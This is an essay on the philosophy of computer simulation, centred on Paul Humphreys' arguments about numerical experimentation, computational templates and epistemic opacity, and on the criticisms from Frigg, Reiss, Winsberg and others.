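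She also has to manage error, partly because the model may contain assumptions that contradict the theory. In a gas, for instance, pressure changes steeply across a shock wave, in a layer too thin for any practical grid to resolve. Von Neumann and Robert Richtmyer dealt with this by exaggerating the gas's viscosity and heat conduction until the shock was a few grid cells thick. Later techniques, such as the piecewise parabolic method, are more elaborate, and physicists have used them on problems ranging from laboratory flows to supernovae. Fluid theory alone doesn't justify these techniques, and physicists trust them largely because they have worked before. Winsberg says of them what Ian Hacking said of experiments, that they "have a life of their own".

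This complicates the inference view without refuting it. In the π example, a theorem guarantees that large samples very probably give nearly the right answer. For a shock wave, the corresponding premise is that the false viscosity doesn't spoil the features of interest, and much of the support for it is past success. Beisbart and Norton can add this premise to the argument, but a sceptical physicist's questions would mostly be about the premise itself, and calling the simulation an inference doesn't help her assess it.

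Winsberg's criticism of Humphreys depends on how one reads the chapter. If Humphreys thought of runs as trials on a physical computer, he faces the objection about the painting. If he thought simulation lies between theory and experiment, the criticism is milder. Winsberg considers that view "at best, a good place to start", because it leaves open which experimental features simulation has and how it produces knowledge. Humphreys had named one such feature, the sampled trajectory, though only for Monte Carlo methods.

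### Modelled experiments and thought experiments

Beisbart explains the resemblance by arguing that a simulation can model a possible experiment. Setting the starting values stands in for intervening, and looking at the output stands in for observing. In a simulation, a cosmologist can change the distribution of matter in the early universe and see whether galaxies form, which nobody can do with the real universe. Beisbart can therefore accept the similarities that impressed Humphreys without accepting a method halfway to experiment, because a model can resemble something without partly being that thing.

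Buzzoni objected in *Thought experiments, computer simulations, and real world experiments in scientific knowledge* (2025) that this account fits thought experiments equally well. Someone who imagines dropping two bodies tied together also varies the conditions and follows what happens. Buzzoni thinks that every methodological feature of a simulation, a thought experiment or a real experiment has a counterpart in the other two. However, the experimenter interacts causally with the object of study, through her body and her apparatus, only in a real experiment.

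Humphreys illustrates the limits of the other methods with a money box. If someone puts two coins into an empty box and then two more, we know without looking that it holds four. But if that person turns out to be a conjurer, we may have to open the box. A researcher who doubts a simulation's assumptions is in the same position.

Buzzoni does see one difference between simulations and thought experiments. Once started, a simulation runs outside anyone's mind, through physical steps in a machine. This is close to what Humphreys said about implementation on a real computational device, but Buzzoni draws a weaker conclusion from it. The physical steps help explain why calibration and error analysis come up more often with simulations than with thought experiments, but they don't put the researcher in contact with the pollen grain.

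## From the papers of 1995 to Extending Ourselves and the dispute over novelty

Humphreys published two more papers on computational science in 1995. They deal with how scientists, before running a simulation, construct a mathematical model and choose the form in which to write it.

### How scientists build a model

In *Computational science and scientific method* (1995), Humphreys argued that the way scientists construct a model is an integral part of its justification. Many philosophers of science held instead that only an idea's agreement with the evidence can justify it, whether the idea came from a careful derivation or a dream. Humphreys supported his claim by constructing one model in three different ways. He also described the heuristics, or rules of thumb, that guide scientists when they test and modify models.

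The diffusion equation, which describes how heat or a dissolved chemical spreads, illustrates the argument. In one dimension it is ∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x², where u is the temperature or concentration and D measures how fast it spreads. A physicist can derive it from two assumptions about a metal rod: heat is conserved, and it flows from hot to cold at a rate proportional to the temperature gradient. She can also derive it from a crowd of particles on a line, each jumping a distance h to the left or right, with equal chance, every τ seconds. The expected number at a point after a jump is the average of the numbers at its two neighbours before the jump. If h and τ shrink together so that h²/2τ stays equal to D, the result is the diffusion equation. A third route is by analogy, as in 1855, when the physiologist Adolf Fick modelled the spread of salt through water on Joseph Fourier's law for heat.

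The equation is the same each time, but the reasons for believing it differ, and so do the ways of repairing it. It predicts that a drop of ink will instantly reach every part of a long tube, in tiny amounts, which is physically impossible. Someone who derived the equation from jumping particles can trace the mistake to the particles' speed, h/τ, which grows without limit as h and τ shrink in the required way. She can then keep the particles and give their jumps a finite size. If she had copied the equation from a book on heat, she would know only that the prediction is false.

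Construction alone can't justify a model, though. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss make this point in *The Philosophy of Simulation* when discussing Winsberg's work, using a family of economic models of business cycles as their example. Like many simulations, these models start from an established theory and add approximations and simplifications, yet economists do not generally trust their results. Humphreys called construction only part of the justification, so this doesn't refute him, but he still has to explain how much a good derivation should count when the predictions are poor.

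### The written form of an equation

*Computational empiricism* (1995) contains Humphreys' most direct attack on the two standard accounts of theories. He objected to "logical reconstruction", in which philosophers rewrite a theory in a formal language to display its logical structure. He wanted them to take seriously the surface syntax of the mathematics, the equations as scientists write them. He argued that syntactically different versions of one theory can differ in important ways when applied. The semantic account ignores these differences in syntax, so he concluded that it is "inappropriate for some purposes".

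For example, the equation x³ + x = 1 has only one real solution, about 0.682. We can rewrite it as x = 1 − x³ or as x = 1/(1 + x²), and both forms have the same real solution. In a simple numerical method, we put a guess into the right-hand side and use the result as the next guess, much as Hartree did with his electrons. Starting from 0.5, the first form gives 0.875, 0.330, 0.964 and 0.104, and eventually jumps between values close to 0 and 1. The second gives 0.8, 0.610, 0.729, 0.653 and 0.701, and settles on 0.682.

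On the semantic account, the two forms are equivalent because the same number satisfies both. A defender could blame the method, since Newton's method finds the answer from either form if it starts at 0.5. But Newton's method is also applied to a written formula, and someone has to choose a method that suits the formula she has. The qualification "for some purposes" matters, however. If the purpose is to say what a theory claims about the world, the wording makes no difference, and Humphreys' argument does not count against the semantic account.

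PhilArchive lists Pierre-Simon Laplace's essay on probability among the references in Humphreys' paper. In the essay, Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the entire future from the present state of the universe. Such a being would never need to prefer one formulation to another, whereas scientists do because their time and computing power are limited.

Humphreys also argued that empiricism should give a greater role to perceptual knowledge and less to propositional knowledge, which can be stated in sentences. The faulty predator-and-prey calculation suggests why. A table of its results contains hundreds of pairs of numbers, none of them obviously wrong, whereas a graph immediately shows a curve spiralling outwards. Frigg and Reiss later objected to similar remarks in Humphreys' 2004 book, saying that a preference for pictures is a matter of psychology. The objection is weak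 because scientists do not notice everything in their data, and an ecologist who finds an error only because she saw the graph has learned something from it.

### Templates

Humphreys brought the two lines of argument together in *Computational Models* (2002). He proposed organising our picture of science around computational templates, which are solvable mathematical forms that scientists reuse in different fields. The diffusion equation, for example, describes the spread of heat and salt and, with some changes, the movement of share prices. The idea goes back to the 1995 paper on method, which cites Walter Karplus's book on analog simulation and the volume of Richard Feynman's lectures that shows that the equations of electrostatics also describe heat flow and stretched membranes.

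In Humphreys' account, a template comes with construction assumptions, such as the idealisations and approximations used to derive it. It also has a correction set, which indicates what to change when the model fails. A physicist who leaves air resistance out of a pendulum model knows from the start that it is the first thing to add back. Lappi (2007), a cognitive scientist, explains that a modeller's intended interpretation makes the model plausible before any test and suggests which parts to revise first and which are "non-negotiable".

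Humphreys used these features against certain conventionalist views. He argued that a computational model has an interpretation that scientists cannot remove and a justification that precedes testing. Templates can still move between fields, because scientists can abstract a template from an interpreted model and then interpret it again in a new field, where they need new reasons to trust it. For example, conservation of heat gives an economist no reason to use the diffusion equation for share prices. She might instead start from the jumping particles, with prices in place of positions, and check whether successive price changes are close to independent.

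He also defended a selective realism, on which we cannot infer from a theory alone what its users believe exists. In the random-walk derivation, for example, a physicist can believe that the particles exist without believing that they move on a grid.

Lappi's own case doesn't entirely fit the account. It is Hannes Leitgeb's proof that the changes of state in certain neural networks correspond to rules of inference in a system of logic. Lappi takes the shared template to be an abstract structure behind both, with no standard written form of its own. If he is right, at least one template isn't a piece of syntax and looks more like the structures of the semantic account. The case also differs from Humphreys' examples because it is meant to explain how two kinds of system are related, not to predict anything.

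Knuuttila and Loettgers, in *Magnetized Memories*, object that Humphreys stressed tractability and neglected the concepts that move between fields along with the mathematics. They discuss a model of disordered magnets that researchers have also applied to neural networks and financial markets. The magnet model is useful for studying memory partly because it shows how a large number of simple units can settle together into a stable pattern, and a researcher needs that idea before she would think to try the equations.

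Humphreys developed his position further in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines* (2019), where he distinguished theoretical templates from formal ones. He argued against Thomas Kuhn, who thought that scientists apply general equations to new cases by seeing similarities to examples they learned as students. Humphreys replied that in some cases scientists can make the process explicit, without relying on similarity or tacit knowledge. This is a better reply to Kuhn than to Knuuttila and Loettgers, because a researcher who can state every assumption behind a transfer may still have needed the concept to think of it.

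### The book

*Extending Ourselves* (2004) kept Humphreys' central claim from 1990 almost word for word, calling computational science "a significant and permanent addition to the methods of science". It still emphasized syntax and how scientists construct models, but it replaced the working definition of simulation. It mainly added a comparison between computers and scientific instruments, and the idea of epistemic opacity.

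The book's description on PhilPeople presents the comparison as the basis for a new kind of empiricism. Telescopes and microscopes have extended what people can observe, and computers have extended the mathematics they can use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers have since treated simulations as scientific instruments. Humphreys' parallel doesn't require a computer to detect anything. A program that simulates a star collects no light from it, but like a telescope, it lets an astronomer do something she could not do unaided.

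A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to justifying its result. Reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thagard picks out two sources of opacity that it describes: a computation may be too fast for anyone to follow in detail, or there may be no explicit algorithm linking its inputs to its outputs.

Thagard called the book an excellent appraisal of computing in science and thought that most of its conclusions also held for psychology and neuroscience, although Humphreys drew his examples mainly from physics. The one crucial difference he saw was that many cognitive scientists think minds and brains compute, whereas nobody thinks a planet computes its orbit. For these scientists, a program can therefore be part of the theory as well as a way of working out its consequences.

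Thagard also suspected that Humphreys underestimated the importance of explanation relative to prediction, even in physics. Biologists rarely make precise predictions, and they often use models to show how a mechanism could produce what they observe. The criticism also fits the early papers, where the usual problem is how to get a number out of an equation. In Thagard's summary, Humphreys did allow simple mechanisms in models used for understanding, but only if there was good reason to think that they corresponded to something real in the system. Thagard agreed that many economic models failed this test, and he proposed giving the simulated people more realistic psychology.

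### Frigg and Reiss

By the mid-2000s, several philosophers were claiming that simulation required a new philosophy of science. Frigg and Reiss disagreed, and attacked four claims in an article for the journal *Synthese*. They agreed with Humphreys that computational science is a permanent addition to scientific method, but argued that it raises "few if any new philosophical problems".

The metaphysical claim is that simulations create parallel worlds in which scientists can experiment under better conditions than in the real one. Frigg and Reiss replied that scientists constantly study one system to learn about another, as when they give drugs to mice, so simulation isn't special in this respect.

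Frigg and Reiss discussed the epistemic claim, that simulations require a new theory of knowledge, mainly in connection with Winsberg. They conceded more here than their summary suggests. If a model with an analytic solution fits the data badly and the algebra is correct, the modelling assumptions are at fault, but if a computational model fits badly, the fault may lie in the assumptions, the algorithm or both. Even a good fit is ambiguous, because two errors may have cancelled out. Frigg and Reiss called this a version of a problem raised by the physicist Pierre Duhem, that a failed prediction does not show which of several assumptions is false, but they accepted that it was new for models.

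Frigg and Reiss used the example of a pendulum with a hinge in the middle of its arm to argue against the semantic claim, that simulations change how theories and models relate to the world. The equation of motion has an analytic solution when the hinge is locked, but scientists have to calculate the motion numerically when it is free. The symbol for the angle of the hinge still means the angle of the hinge, so Frigg and Reiss saw no change in how the equation relates to the world. They cited Humphreys' 1990 paper and his 1995 paper on method among the sources of the semantic claim.

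The methodological claim is that simulation lies between theory and experiment. Humphreys had written in "Numerical Experimentation" that numerical experiments were "a new kind of scientific method", intermediate between the two. Frigg and Reiss took "between" literally, as a position on a scale of reliability, and found no such ordering, since experiments can mislead badly when the system in the laboratory differs from the one outside. They quote the philosopher Max Black's remark that too small a model of a uranium bomb "will fail to explode". The claim is true as a metaphor, but it is equally true of thought experiments and ordinary mathematical models.

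### Humphreys' reply

Humphreys replied in the same journal in 2009. He agreed about parallel worlds, saying he had never believed in them, and now thought that "in between" was best understood as a metaphor. This was a retreat from his wording in 1994, although he still cited the 1994 chapter for one way in which simulations resemble experiments. He did not change his position on the other two claims. He argued that computational methods were novel mainly because they "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Philosophers had always studied what people can know, but now people had to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

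His first point was opacity, and he now added a stronger sense of the term. A process is essentially opaque to a person if, given her nature, she cannot know all of its epistemically relevant elements. A simulation might perform a trillion operations, which would take a person more than 31,000 years to check at one per second. Dividing the work doesn't help as it does with a long proof, where somebody understands each part.

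The definition of opacity depends heavily on the word "relevant", and Humphreys said only that what counts as relevant will vary with the kind of process. The theorem behind the π estimate covers all the random points at once, so a researcher may not need to know about each one. Opacity is a more serious problem for the artificially thickened shock wave, which has no such guarantee. The term and the definition come from the later work, although Humphreys had raised a related question in his 1989 grant proposal.

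Another of his examples was agent-based models. These simulate many individuals, and large-scale patterns may appear that nobody put into the rules. Humphreys said such patterns "can only be arrived at by simulation". In a footnote, however, he mentioned that Thomas Schelling worked out the first versions of his model of residential segregation by hand. So finding such a pattern may require working through the steps, but doing so doesn't always require a computer.

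On semantics, Humphreys distinguished what a theory's symbols mean from how scientists apply the theory, since a theory can be completely interpreted and still be impossible to apply. He therefore thought the hinged pendulum example addressed the wrong question. Frigg and Reiss had anticipated this reply, and said that if "application" is taken so broadly, the claim merely repeats that some equations need numerical solution. The two sides agree about the pendulum but disagree about whether a philosophical account of theories should include the work of getting results from them. Humphreys had demanded in 1990 that it should, and argued for this in more detail in "Computational empiricism".

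Frigg and Reiss also imagined a mathematician discovering new functions that solve the pendulum equation. Humphreys answered that the relation between model and application would then change, because it would no longer be opaque. But an exact solution can also be opaque, since nobody could follow all the terms needed to calculate an orbit from Sundman's series.

His third point was about time. A simulation takes time to compute, and its output may represent events in time. Frigg and Reiss had suspected him of thinking that the computing time imitates the time represented, which he denied. He argued instead that a prediction must arrive before the event. If a forecast of tomorrow's weather takes a week to compute, it isn't a prediction, even though the same conclusion follows from the same equations.

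He added that the schedule for updating a model can change its results. Suppose two neighbours, one voting yes and the other no, each copy the other's vote. If they update together, they swap votes for ever, but if one updates first, they agree from then on. The order of steps therefore matters, but a mathematician can specify it without knowing how long the steps take on any machine. The argument about forecasts is stronger. Humphreys came close to the subject in 1994 with his remark about real computational devices, but he distinguished the two roles of time only later, in the book.

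The fourth point was that philosophers of computational science have to consider what is possible in practice. Frigg and Reiss had supposed that a future computer might calculate every state "in no time at all", and Humphreys called this a fantasy. He accepted arguments about what is possible in principle when the aim is to show that some knowledge is unattainable. For other purposes he thought they relied on too idealised a picture of the scientist, which he compared to the perfectly rational agents that behavioural economists had abandoned. He returned to his example of quantum chemistry and listed other practical constraints, such as old code that a research team has to keep using. Of the four points, this one has the clearest source in the 1990 paper, where the whole argument depended on tractability.

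Humphreys conceded that nothing in philosophy is entirely new, and Frigg and Reiss conceded that simulation raises some specific new questions. They still disagreed about how different a problem must be from earlier ones to count as new. Opacity is Humphreys' best candidate for a new problem. It differs from Duhem's problem of which assumption to blame, which a scientist can face even when she has followed every step of the calculation.

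### The collection of 2019

Humphreys reprinted "Computer Simulations" at the start of *Philosophical Papers* (2019), which contains fourteen published papers and a new one on social dynamics. Each of the book's four parts ends with a retrospective postscript. Three other papers on computational science follow "Computer Simulations", and all three argue that traditional approaches to scientific method cannot account for the new methods. The abstract for the reprint describes computational science as "a new kind of science", with computer simulation as a special case. In the original abstract, Humphreys claimed only a "permanent addition".
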